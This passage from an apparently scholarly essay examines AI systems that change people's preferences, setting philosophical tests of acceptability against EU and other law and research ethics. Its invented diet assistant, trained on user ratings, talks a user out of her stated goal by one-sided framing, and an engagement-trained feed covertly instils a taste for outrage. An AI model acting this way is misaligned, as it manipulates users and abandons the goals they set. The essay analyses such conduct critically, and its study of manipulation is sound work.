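In the longest follow-up, on policy attitudes, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up. They argue that an effect that lasts for months can't easily come from participants telling researchers what they want to hear. That seems right, but an effect this small matters only if people have many such conversations.

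Whether the effect would add up over repeated conversations depends on how it faded, and two measurements aren't enough to determine that. If it shrank by the same proportion every month, it lost about 17% a month. Someone who had an equally persuasive conversation every month for a year would then be about 55 points more favourable a month after the last one. If nearly all of the effect disappeared within days and the remaining 1.9 points lasted, the same person would be about 23 points more favourable. Both figures are probably too high, because later conversations may have less effect.

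None of these experiments tested repeated persuasion over a year, which Hackenburg and colleagues list among the questions for future research. Rahman and colleagues didn't measure values again after the session, so their study can't show whether daily chatbot users would keep returning to their old priorities or gradually adopt new ones. Kirk and colleagues' trial ended when participants lost access to the model, so it can't show whether they still wanted AI companionship a few months later.

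## Which AI-caused changes of preference are acceptable?

A company that changes what people want can easily ask them afterwards whether they mind. Their approval is among the weakest tests of whether the change is acceptable, because a thorough enough influence also makes people approve of it. The other tests disagree with one another, even about simple cases.

In 2022, Franklin and colleagues called for research on which preference changes people want and which are ethically permissible. Three invented cases show how the proposed answers differ. In each case, an experiment has already shown that the person's preferences changed, not just their beliefs or options.

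A thirteen-year-old uses an AI tutor to pass an exam. She finds mathematics dull and has never wondered whether she wants to love it. The tutor keeps giving her puzzles she can nearly solve, and by spring she is doing them on the bus for fun.

A man opens a social feed after dinner to read news of his town. The feed is trained to get replies, so it shows him more and more posts about strangers behaving badly. A year later he looks forward to being angry in the evening. He is proud of his anger because he thinks only people who don't care stay calm.

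On Monday, a woman asks an AI assistant to help her keep to a diet, and warns it that she will try to wriggle out. She has no medical need to lose weight. On Thursday night, tired and hungry, she complains, and the assistant talks about the long dinners with her sister that she is missing. It tells her nothing false and nothing new, and leaves out every reason for going on. She gives up the diet. A month later she no longer wants to be thinner, and she is glad. (The developer trained the assistant on users' ratings, and users rate it higher when it agrees with them.)

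### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) bases a theory of free will on second-order desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want a cigarette. Central to the theory are second-order volitions, which are wishes that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt's unwilling addict acts on a will he does not want to have when he takes his drug. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act. Gerald Dworkin later built an account of autonomy on this idea, in which people are autonomous if they can examine their first-order preferences and accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

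By this test, the pupil's love of mathematics is acceptable, because she is glad to have it. Unfortunately, the man's taste for outrage is acceptable too, because he resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, who would not give up his craving if he could. The dieter's change was unacceptable on Thursday, when it went against her wish to keep to the diet, but became acceptable at some point in the following month, when she no longer had that wish.

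Marilyn Friedman illustrated a problem with Dworkin's theory using an example that Colburn (2011) discusses at length in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. A woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Dworkin's theory gives priority to the higher-order wish, although her reluctance to wash the dishes may be the most independent thing about her. Higher-order preferences also have causes, and someone else may have instilled them.

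Gary Watson asked in 1975 why second-order volitions should have any special authority. If a desire needs the approval of a second-order volition, that volition seems to need the approval of a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing himself decisively to a desire, but Watson called this arbitrary. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, recounts that Frankfurt later admitted this part of his account was "terribly obscure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt's next answer was that the person must be satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance. This ends the regress, but the man with the feed feels no restlessness either, and an influence that changed both his desires and his opinion of them would leave nothing in him to resist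 it.

Frankfurt's 1971 paper also suggests a stricter standard, by which a person can lack freedom even when his will matches his second-order volitions, if the match is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". This standard counts against the man's anger, because the feed brought his anger and his pride into line with each other. But the tutor did much the same for the pupil, so it counts against her love of mathematics as well.

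### Being able to know why

Many philosophers have concluded that a person's present state of mind does not by itself determine whether she is autonomous. Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that they also require the absence of certain influences in her past. It is difficult to say which influences these are.

Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour, and stops wanting them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, which means unconsciously changing one's preferences to fit the available options, and thought it threatened autonomy. He had no such objection to character planning, in which someone deliberately works on wanting what she can have. Colburn objects that Elster never found a principled difference between the two. The difference can't be that one process is unconscious, because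 most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire to go to sleep.

For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. A person decides for herself when she would endorse her values on reflection and the reflection is her own, which he argues covert influence prevents. An explanation for a preference is covert if it is necessarily hidden from the person, so that it would no longer be the right explanation if she knew about it. Aesop's fox can't think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on disliking them for their sourness. Planning one's own character isn't covert in this way, because the person knows what she is doing.

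Colburn borrows his modern examples from Roger Crisp. In one, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and the audience leaves wanting ice cream and thinking of how nice it tastes. In another, a cosmetics brand plays on an unconscious wish for adventure. If the brand said openly, "Do you have a sense of adventure? Then use this brand of cosmetics", the link between adventure and the cosmetics would look ridiculous and stop working.

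A person can be unaware of an influence without it being covert. X has published code from its ranking system, so a user who hasn't read it is merely uninformed. The pupil could find out how the tutor chose her puzzles and readily agree that this is why she loves mathematics. The man thinks he gets angry because he cares. He would struggle to keep believing that if he accepted that software had picked the posts to get him to reply, so the influence on him is probably covert. The dieter knows who talked her out of the diet and how. She doesn't know about the ratings, but learning about them would not make her enjoy the dinners with her sister any less.

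According to Colburn, someone who has failed to change her own character might ask an expert in covert influence to change it, and this could still be character planning because she made the important decision openly. Similarly, a user could ask an app to make her like vegetables without telling her how.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with covertly formed preferences. He says "the reason she wants ice cream" can mean what caused the want, such as flashing adverts, or what justifies it, such as the taste, and both answers can be correct. He adds that what started a preference may differ from what sustains it. A man who took up the harp to impress a neighbour may play it twenty years later because he loves the sound. Bruckner wants people to reflect on both what they prefer and how they came to prefer it, and he thinks Colburn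 is sympathetic to adding a condition about whether they would repudiate the preference after reflecting.

That would be a sensible fix, and researchers could test it by telling people how a feed had influenced them and seeing whether they kept the new preference. However, the feed would already have changed the people making that judgment.

In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) proposes that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. If he is right, and a user's preference for outrage has a covert explanation, a platform can't defend an outrage feed by saying that it gives the user what he wants.

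### Engaging reflective choice

According to Franklin and colleagues, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an attempt to change behaviour manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The outrage feed clearly fails this test. The assistant gave the dieter reasons, but only on one side, and at an hour when she was badly placed to weigh them. The tutor is an awkward case because it exercised the pupil's reasoning every day but never invited her to consider whether to love mathematics, and people come to love most things in this way.

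The test also seems to rule out some influences that few people mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. These work by non-rational means and may give the smoker no new information, yet they don't clearly manipulate him. A defender of Sunstein's test could answer that engagement is a matter of degree, and that the pictures draw the smoker's attention to something relevant to his decision. The same answer would excuse the tutor, since the puzzles showed the pupil what mathematics is like. But someone then has to judge what is relevant to a decision, and the assistant's developer could claim that dinners with a sister are relevant too.

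Sunstein and Richard Thaler also developed libertarian paternalism, which permits nudging people towards goals they already have, without coercion or material incentives. It rules out changing the goals themselves. It therefore rules out what the assistant did, because the assistant abandoned the goal the dieter had given it. Read strictly, it also rules out what the tutor did, because the pupil's goal was to pass an exam. Because libertarian paternalism is about helping people get what they already want, it gives little guidance on which new preferences are acceptable.

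### What she would want after ideal reflection

Many writers say that serving a person's interests means respecting the preferences she would have under ideal conditions, usually rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time. Under these conditions, the pupil would probably still love mathematics. The man might lose his taste for outrage if he saw how unrepresentative the people in his feed were, though some people know this and stay angry. It is less clear what the dieter would prefer, because the answer may depend on whether she reflects alone on Monday morning or at her sister's table.

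Franklin and colleagues argue that answering such a question takes a meta-preference, because somebody has to decide which conditions are ideal. Some people trust calm deliberation, while others feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. The paper cites Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009) as evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. So ideal reflection can't replace a person's meta-preferences as the standard, because the definition of "ideal" already depends on them.

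This seems to start another regress. If the dieter's actual meta-preferences determine the conditions, an AI system may already have shaped them. If her ideal meta-preferences determine the conditions, someone has to say what conditions are ideal for forming those, and the same question arises one level up. Franklin and colleagues already go up a level when they describe the desire for consistency in one's ethics as a third-order preference.

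The series could end at conditions that a person reflecting under them would choose again. But the dieter may have two such stopping points. On Monday morning she thinks that a clear head shows what she really wants, and at dinner she thinks that good company does. In each state she would choose to reflect in that state again, but the two lead her to opposite conclusions about the diet, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

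However, the argument for meta-preferences goes too far in one respect. The fact that people have preferences about the conditions for reflection doesn't show that nothing else could justify those conditions. A woman about to swallow poison that she thinks is aspirin has a reason to want the facts, even if she has never formed a view about full information. The argument is more convincing about whether to reflect calmly or with emotion, because it is hard to say what would make either condition correct for everybody.

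*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* raises a different objection to a similar method in behavioural economics, which tries to recover people's true preferences by removing the effects of error. It argues that the method assumes a rational agent inside each person, and that choices can depend on context without any error of reasoning. If a man takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, he may not have reasoned badly either time. Correcting his errors would then not reveal which he really prefers.

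### Asking the later self

Approval afterwards needs no speculation about ideal conditions, and the pupil, the man and the dieter would all give it.

For some changes, there seems to be no better judge than the person's later self. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and that having one may change what she cares about. Her present preferences are a poor guide to an experience she can't imagine, and her later ones don't exist yet. But the change also shapes the later self's judgment, so a cult could pass a test of later approval by indoctrinating its members effectively.

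In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposed that a person should give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the dieter values keeping to the diet at 6 and giving it up at 2 on Monday, but at 1 and 5 a month later. With equal weights, both options average 3.5, so the choice depends on the weights. If the assistant had made her so fond of second helpings that she later valued giving up at 9, giving up would win by 5.5 to 3.5. Pettigrew was writing about people who decide for themselves. If a company used his method to judge its own influence, it would score better by changing people's preferences more strongly, much as training on engagement favoured turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

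Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people both before and after a change in their preferences. For example, Meta could ask its users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, have the recommender take the answer into account, and ask later whether they approve of any change. They warn that platforms have a conflict of interest, that following some meta-preferences may be ethically unacceptable, and that philosophers dispute whether one can compare a person's different selves. Asking beforehand would have ruled out what the assistant did, because the dieter had said exactly what she didn't want. The man would probably have said no as well. The pupil would have given no clear answer, so a rule that required a clear yes in advance would have stopped the tutor.

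In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew himself describes someone, Holt, who would have said no. Holt has never wanted children but gives in to pressure from a partner and from a society that punishes childless people. Raising the child changes how Holt sees parenthood, and games that once looked dull and repetitive come to seem part of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective.

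He doesn't think this of everyone whose preferences formed under unjust pressure. One of his examples is a person whose family punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment, and who now sincerely prefers to give things away. If she offers a guest an ornament, it is still somewhat wrong for the guest to take it. In another example, a person agrees to risky surgery that might let her keep working, because she grew up in a society that teaches that only productive lives have value.

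Pettigrew says the difference lies in how the preferences formed. Holt's preferences came from attention to the child, which left Holt room to make up their own mind. The threat of punishment left the generous person little room to do that. The patient had that room but lacked resources, such as access to other ways of thinking.

The pupil came to love mathematics by paying attention to it, so that change is easily acceptable. But if attention were enough, the change caused by the feed would be acceptable too, because the man has paid close attention to outrage for a year. The point about resources better explains what is wrong with his case, since the feed gave him hardly any other way of seeing strangers. The dieter heard one side on Thursday but had a month to remember the other.

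Pettigrew's argument also separates the question of whether a preference was wrongly caused from the question of whether it deserves respect. The pressure on Holt was unjust, but the preference it produced still deserves respect. Similarly, a company may do wrong by causing a preference that other people should respect once it exists.

### Being able to turn back

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that changes in people's values can be legitimate or illegitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind. Freezing everyone's values would therefore also be a failure. Legitimacy in her sense depends on how the change came about, as it does for political institutions, so one can judge it without first deciding whether the new values are good.

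To judge whether a preference change is legitimate, Ammann looks mainly at whether the person determines the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. In one of her examples, Daniel is bored at a friend's jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he loves it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate but not Elsa's. She finds a third case mixed, in which Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system suggests many videos about it. Finley had no inkling of wanting to love jazz, the company's interests shaped the algorithm, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, but nobody subjected Finley to the drugs and pressure that the cult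 used on Elsa.

The man with the feed is in Finley's position. He can close the app any evening, but that protects him little once he no longer wants to. The pupil had no inkling either, and she could not stop because she had an exam to pass. Apart from what they came to love, their two cases look more alike than most people would expect. The dieter could have ended the conversation or gone back to her diet on Friday, but the process was the opposite of the one she had asked for.

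One objection to Ammann's criterion is that some worthwhile changes have a point of no return and are dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann accepts that her criterion would forbid some changes that would have turned out well, but she thinks that giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

### What makes influence manipulative

Carroll and colleagues start from the bad cases. They describe four elements that a definition of manipulation might use, without settling on a definition.

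The first is incentive, and all three invented systems could have one. Software that puts mathematics exercises in the best order for learning is designed with an incentive to change its pupils, and would be useless without it. An incentive isn't strictly necessary for manipulation either, since an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance.

Intent is meant to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They make no claim about whether it has a mind. They describe a definition by Ashton, in which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. The feed had other posts to show, and it gained from the man's replies. Whether it foresaw a change in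 his tastes depends on what the model represents internally, which outsiders can't easily inspect. Researchers could instead alter how a system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

They think that manipulation probably has to be covert. If a person knows about an influence and assents to it, they call it persuasion, and if he knows but doesn't assent, they call it coercion. Neither term fits well when a man knows that a feed is making him angrier, hates it, and opens it every night anyway. On a definition the paper cites, a coercer reduces someone's acceptable choices to one, but this man has others, such as reading a book. He is closer to Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

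Requiring manipulation to be harmful would clear the tutor. On one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires deciding what would have happened otherwise and what counts as better off. For the dieter, that means deciding whether she is better off thinner or eating at her sister's table, which the tests were supposed to help answer. Some researchers have avoided the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues reply that a person can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics.

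### Where the tests disagree

Several of the entries below are judgement calls, and different details would change them.

| Is the change acceptable if the test is that... | Tutor | Outrage feed | Diet assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person endorses the new desire (Frankfurt) | Yes | Yes | Not on Thursday, but yes a month later |
| The preference has no covert explanation (Colburn) | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
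| The influence engages reflective choice (Sunstein) | Partly | No | Partly |
| The person would want it after ideal reflection | Probably | Probably not | Depends on the conditions |
| The later self approves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The earlier and later selves both approve | Unclear, as she had no view before | Probably not | No |
| The person had room and resources to decide (Pettigrew) | Yes | No | Mostly |
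| The person directed the process and could turn back (Ammann) | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| At least one element of manipulation is missing (Carroll and colleagues) | Yes, harm | Only if the feed had no intent | Depends on whether she was harmed |

The simplest way to distinguish the tutor from the feed is to claim that mathematics is worth loving and outrage isn't. Most of these tests are meant to work without such a claim, because people disagree about what is worth wanting and few would trust a technology company to decide. Still, that judgment may explain many people's reactions to the cases.

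Experiments described by The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggest that people's judgments about someone's true self depend partly on whether they think her desires are good. Participants read about a person who rejected one of her own desires. They thought a desire to do something bad was not part of her true self, but tended to think a desire to do something good was. Frankfurt's test would treat the two cases alike, because she rejected the desire in both. The experiments were not about AI, and a view about someone's true self is not the same as a view about who may change it.

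The experiments on recommenders and chatbots described so far measured how much people changed, but none asked them which kinds of AI influence on their preferences they would accept. A study of acceptance could show people cases like the tutor and the feed, and separately vary the method of influence, the resulting taste and whether the person had agreed beforehand. If the open methods always led to a taste for mathematics and the hidden ones to a taste for outrage, researchers couldn't tell whether people objected to the method or to the outrage.

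## Have the legal and research-ethics rules been written?

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI systems, but a system that changes what people like without seriously harming them will usually be lawful. No law in the EU, the United States, Britain or China protects preferences by name. The rules for experiments have changed less, and in most cases a company can still test a new feed on millions of users without asking them or an outside ethics board.

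### The ban in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Franklin and colleagues published their call in 2022. They cited Article 5 as a sign that lawmakers already cared about how people change as well as the result. The 2021 draft proposed banning AI systems that used "subliminal techniques" to distort a person's behaviour in a way that caused physical or psychological harm.

The European Parliament rewrote the ban in June 2023. Its version, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* reproduces, extended the ban to manipulative and deceptive techniques and to systems that had the effect of distorting behaviour, even if nobody intended it. It also narrowed the ban by requiring that the distortion impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and that the harm be significant. The final Act kept all these changes.

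The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, the European Commission argues for a narrow reading of the ban, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The guidelines are non-binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

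### A slow change of taste under Article 5

In the earlier example, a feed trained to get replies gave a man a taste for outrage over a year. The ban applies only if the feed used a forbidden technique, the technique distorted his behaviour by impairing his ability to make an informed decision, and significant harm followed or was reasonably likely.

The technique is the easiest condition to meet. The Commission counts a technique as subliminal if the person is unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions or on how they form values and opinions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* had recommended a similar definition. The Commission also includes systems that learned to manipulate people without anyone intending it, for example by exploiting human feedback during training, so the feed's developer couldn't escape the ban just by saying it only wanted replies. But the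 Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have controls. A platform that published its code and offered a "see less like this" button would probably claim that exemption.

The conditions about behaviour and decisions are hard to apply to a slow change of taste. The feed must have appreciably impaired the man's ability to make an informed decision, and so led him to one he would not otherwise have made. After a year he opens the app because he enjoys being angry. He knows what he will find and gets what he wants, so it is hard to say what impairs his decision to open it. Each earlier decision to read one more post was too small to look like a material distortion.

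A regulator's best argument would be that the man was not fully informed when he started using the feed. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires understanding how the AI system may affect one's own behaviour, and in his first week the man had no idea that the feed might change what he enjoyed. But the same is true of almost everybody who has ever used a recommender.

Harm is the hardest condition to meet. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a new taste is none of these. But it accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, and that lasting or irreversible harm is typically significant. The ban might apply if the man's anger kept him from sleeping or made him depressed, but probably not if he only became angrier. The feed that filled a woman's evenings with woodworking would almost certainly be lawful.

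Whether the ban in Article 5 applies depends largely on harm, as one of the Commission's examples shows. The Commission places a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and away from smoking outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. Article 5 would therefore allow such a chatbot to change what people want by hidden means, although other laws might not.

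Article 5 gives children extra protection through a separate ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require an impaired decision, but it does require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. The Commission notes that practices which keep children dependent on a service could help to shape their values and beliefs. It also lists AI systems that support children's learning among the harmless cases, so the ban is unlikely to cover the tutor that got a pupil to love mathematics.

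Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this separate ban, because anyone can be lonely. A companion chatbot that exploits loneliness could still break the main ban. In the Commission's examples, an app may be illegal if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, but it isn't illegal merely because seeming human makes it more appealing.

### Should the law have said "preferences"?

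*Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a 2023 paper by Matija Franklin, Rebecca Gorman and Philip Moreira Tomei, argued that the ban should cover preferences as well as behaviour. A system might distort what someone wants now but affect what she does only much later. A regulator who looked only for distorted behaviour would find nothing at first, and might later struggle to trace the changed behaviour to the system.

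There are good reasons to hesitate. A regulator would have to prove that a person's wants had changed, rather than her beliefs or options, and researchers have not managed this in experiments with millions of users. The proposal also uses the 2022 call's broad definition of preference, which includes some changes of belief. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman would ban only systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" preferences, so the ban would not cover a chatbot that merely told people the truth. But a court would then need a baseline to decide what an undistorted preference is.

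Advertising and education raise the same difficulty because both try to change what people like. The Act's introductory text states that common commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves manipulative. A ban on distorting preferences would need similar exceptions, and most legal disputes would probably be about those exceptions.

EU consumer law weakens the objection about proof. Under that law, an authority only has to show that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed what anyone did. Lawmakers could write a rule on preferences in the same way, and authorities could use a company's own experiments as evidence of its designs' likely effects.

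Lawmakers kept the word "behaviour". Parliament's 2023 version of the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also mentioned personality traits, and the paper recommended widening this to all psychological traits, such as suggestibility. Lawmakers instead removed the reference to personality traits and did not add one to psychological traits.

Adding "preferences" to Article 5 might have changed less than Franklin and his co-authors hoped. The Commission already says that effects on behaviour need not have fully materialised, and that the timing of the harm doesn't matter as long as it is reasonably likely. This partly covers the delayed cases that worried them. Causing a harmless change of taste would still be lawful unless lawmakers also removed the harm condition, and Franklin and his co-authors don't say in their one-sentence proposal whether they wanted that.

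### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law could reach more of these cases, because it has no threshold of significant harm. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The ban would cover every trader with an online interface, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

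"Economic behaviour" would cover more than buying things. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". This suits a slow change of taste better than the AI Act does, because the law would protect the man's decision each evening to keep scrolling. Someone would still have to show that the design had distorted that decision, which is difficult if he now likes being angry.

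The proposal also deals with "addictive design". Parliament had asked for a law on this in December 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) report in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text before this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September 2026 proposal on children's online safety. The Digital Fairness Act would let users turn off features such as endless scrolling. The rules should also cover AI chatbots that encourage people to keep coming back, according to a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času*.

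Critics think an off switch asks too much of users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) makes this complaint on behalf of a digital rights group in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Social Democrats in Parliament want addictive features off until a user explicitly agrees to them, and recommendations that don't use personal data as the default. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate for the Greens, called the opt-out a "historic mistake".

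The dispute matters more for preference change than for ordinary overuse. An off switch helps people who scroll more than they want to, and judging by the phone experiment, there are many of them. It doesn't help the man who has come to enjoy his anger and is proud of it, because he doesn't want to turn anything off. If the features were off by default, the platform would have to ask him before the feed had changed him, though he might still say yes without knowing what he was agreeing to.

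The rule on personalised advertising also became narrower. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a package that included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on such advertising covers only minors and the use of sensitive data such as health or religion.

Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply a year after it entered into force. The Commission is already using the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against similar designs. Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media* reports that in July 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break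 that law.

### The United States, Britain and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. Much as in Europe, the need to show harm is an obstacle to acting against a change of taste. States have passed narrower laws. New York's SAFE for Kids Act (2024) requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a child an "addictive feed", roughly one that ranks posts using the child's data. A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to give users known to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break.

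Britain rewrote its consumer law in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Its test, like the EU directive's, is whether a practice is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase or contract that they would not otherwise have made, and the Act does not mention changes in the consumer's tastes.

China has come closest to regulating the aim of changing a user's mind. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, the same month as the call for Preference Science. They forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending and require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations. In 2026 China added rules on human-like AI services. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft of these rules barred providers from designing services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.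 It also required them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The draft clause's phrase "controlling users' psychology" could cover a change in what somebody wants, and the clause did not require harm. But the phrase is vague enough to cover a good deal of ordinary persuasion too. A ban on design goals is also weak because a company can train a chatbot for high ratings, get dependent users as a result, and truthfully say that dependence was never the goal. The EU's wording, "the objective, or the effect", handles that case better.

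### Experiments without consent

The best-known argument for the protocols that Franklin and colleagues requested is an experiment that Facebook ran for a week in January 2012 on 689,003 users. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described it two years later in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook hid some of the positive posts from some users' feeds and some of the negative posts from others'. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. (The experiment measured words, so it doesn't show how anyone felt, let alone what they wanted.)

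Nobody asked these users whether they wanted to take part. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, although Facebook added the word "research" to that policy only months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked on the study, decided its ethics board didn't need to review it because Facebook had conducted the experiment. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent, but acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research.

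The US rules for research on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that the federal government conducts or funds, and many universities extend them to all such research by their staff. They don't generally apply to research that a company funds itself. A Senate bill of 2019, the DETOUR Act, would have required large platforms to get informed consent for psychological experiments and to set up independent review boards, but it didn't pass. US research rules would therefore still let a company run an experiment like Netflix's, on more than eight million subscribers, without outside review. Some companies have set up internal review, as Facebook did in 2014, but they choose the reviewers and the standards.

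The AI Act does not regulate most of this research. It doesn't apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, or to systems built solely for science. The Commission says in its guidelines that developers may try out manipulative techniques during pre-market testing, and that scientists may study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli, provided they follow recognised ethical standards and other EU law. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. The Act requires informed consent for some of these tests, but only under a special scheme for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, which doesn't cover an ordinary video recommender. Article 5 applies when a platform compares two versions of a live feed, but it forbids only what would also be illegal outside an experiment.

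Academic review can also fail. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. Others tailored their arguments to a user's age, gender and politics, which another language model had guessed from the user's old posts. The researchers falsely told that model that the users had given informed consent.

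The university's ethics committee had seen the plan beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the forum's moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers argued that people who knew about the AI would have reacted differently. That is probably true, but there are other ways to handle this problem. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues on policy attitudes, participants didn't know whether their partner was human, but they had at least agreed to be in a study.

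Ordinary consent doesn't fully protect participants in experiments that change preferences. After a deceptive experiment, researchers usually explain the deception, which should correct most false beliefs, but an explanation may not remove a new taste. The right to withdraw also offers less protection, because participants whose preferences have changed may no longer want to withdraw. Researchers would need to ask participants at the start which changes they would accept, follow them long enough to see whether a change fades, and perhaps offer help in reversing it. Neither the Common Rule nor the AI Act specifically requires these steps.

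### What outside researchers can see

The law has become more favourable to the agenda. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply through a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, give examples of what researchers may request, including records of which content individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of tests of new features.

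With the data available under Article 40, researchers could find out whether a platform's own tests left users with different viewing habits, and separate what the feed offered from what people picked. But this wouldn't be enough to show that users' tastes had changed. Article 40 gives researchers no right to run an experiment, so they can't make a platform ask users in January what they want, or show everyone the same new selection in June. The research must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include serious harm to mental well-being and damage to public debate, but not changed preferences as such. A chatbot is covered only if it counts as a large platform or search engine.

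Researchers can also request these platforms' public data without going through the full vetting. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing this kind of access.

### Training for engineers

Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ethics of user manipulation to become a core part of engineers' education. In 2014, after criticism of its emotion experiment, Facebook had taken a small step in that direction by adding its research practices to its six-week course for new engineers. Universities have been teaching more ethics to computer scientists. At Harvard, for example, philosophers have taught sessions in ordinary programming courses since 2017.

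It is hard to tell how much of this concerns manipulation. In *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (2020), Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard analysed 115 university syllabuses. Privacy and law were among the most common topics, but manipulation of users was not one of the main categories. The study came out two years before the call, so it can't show whether the call had any effect, and there seems to be no later count that could.

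## Have the disciplines been combined?

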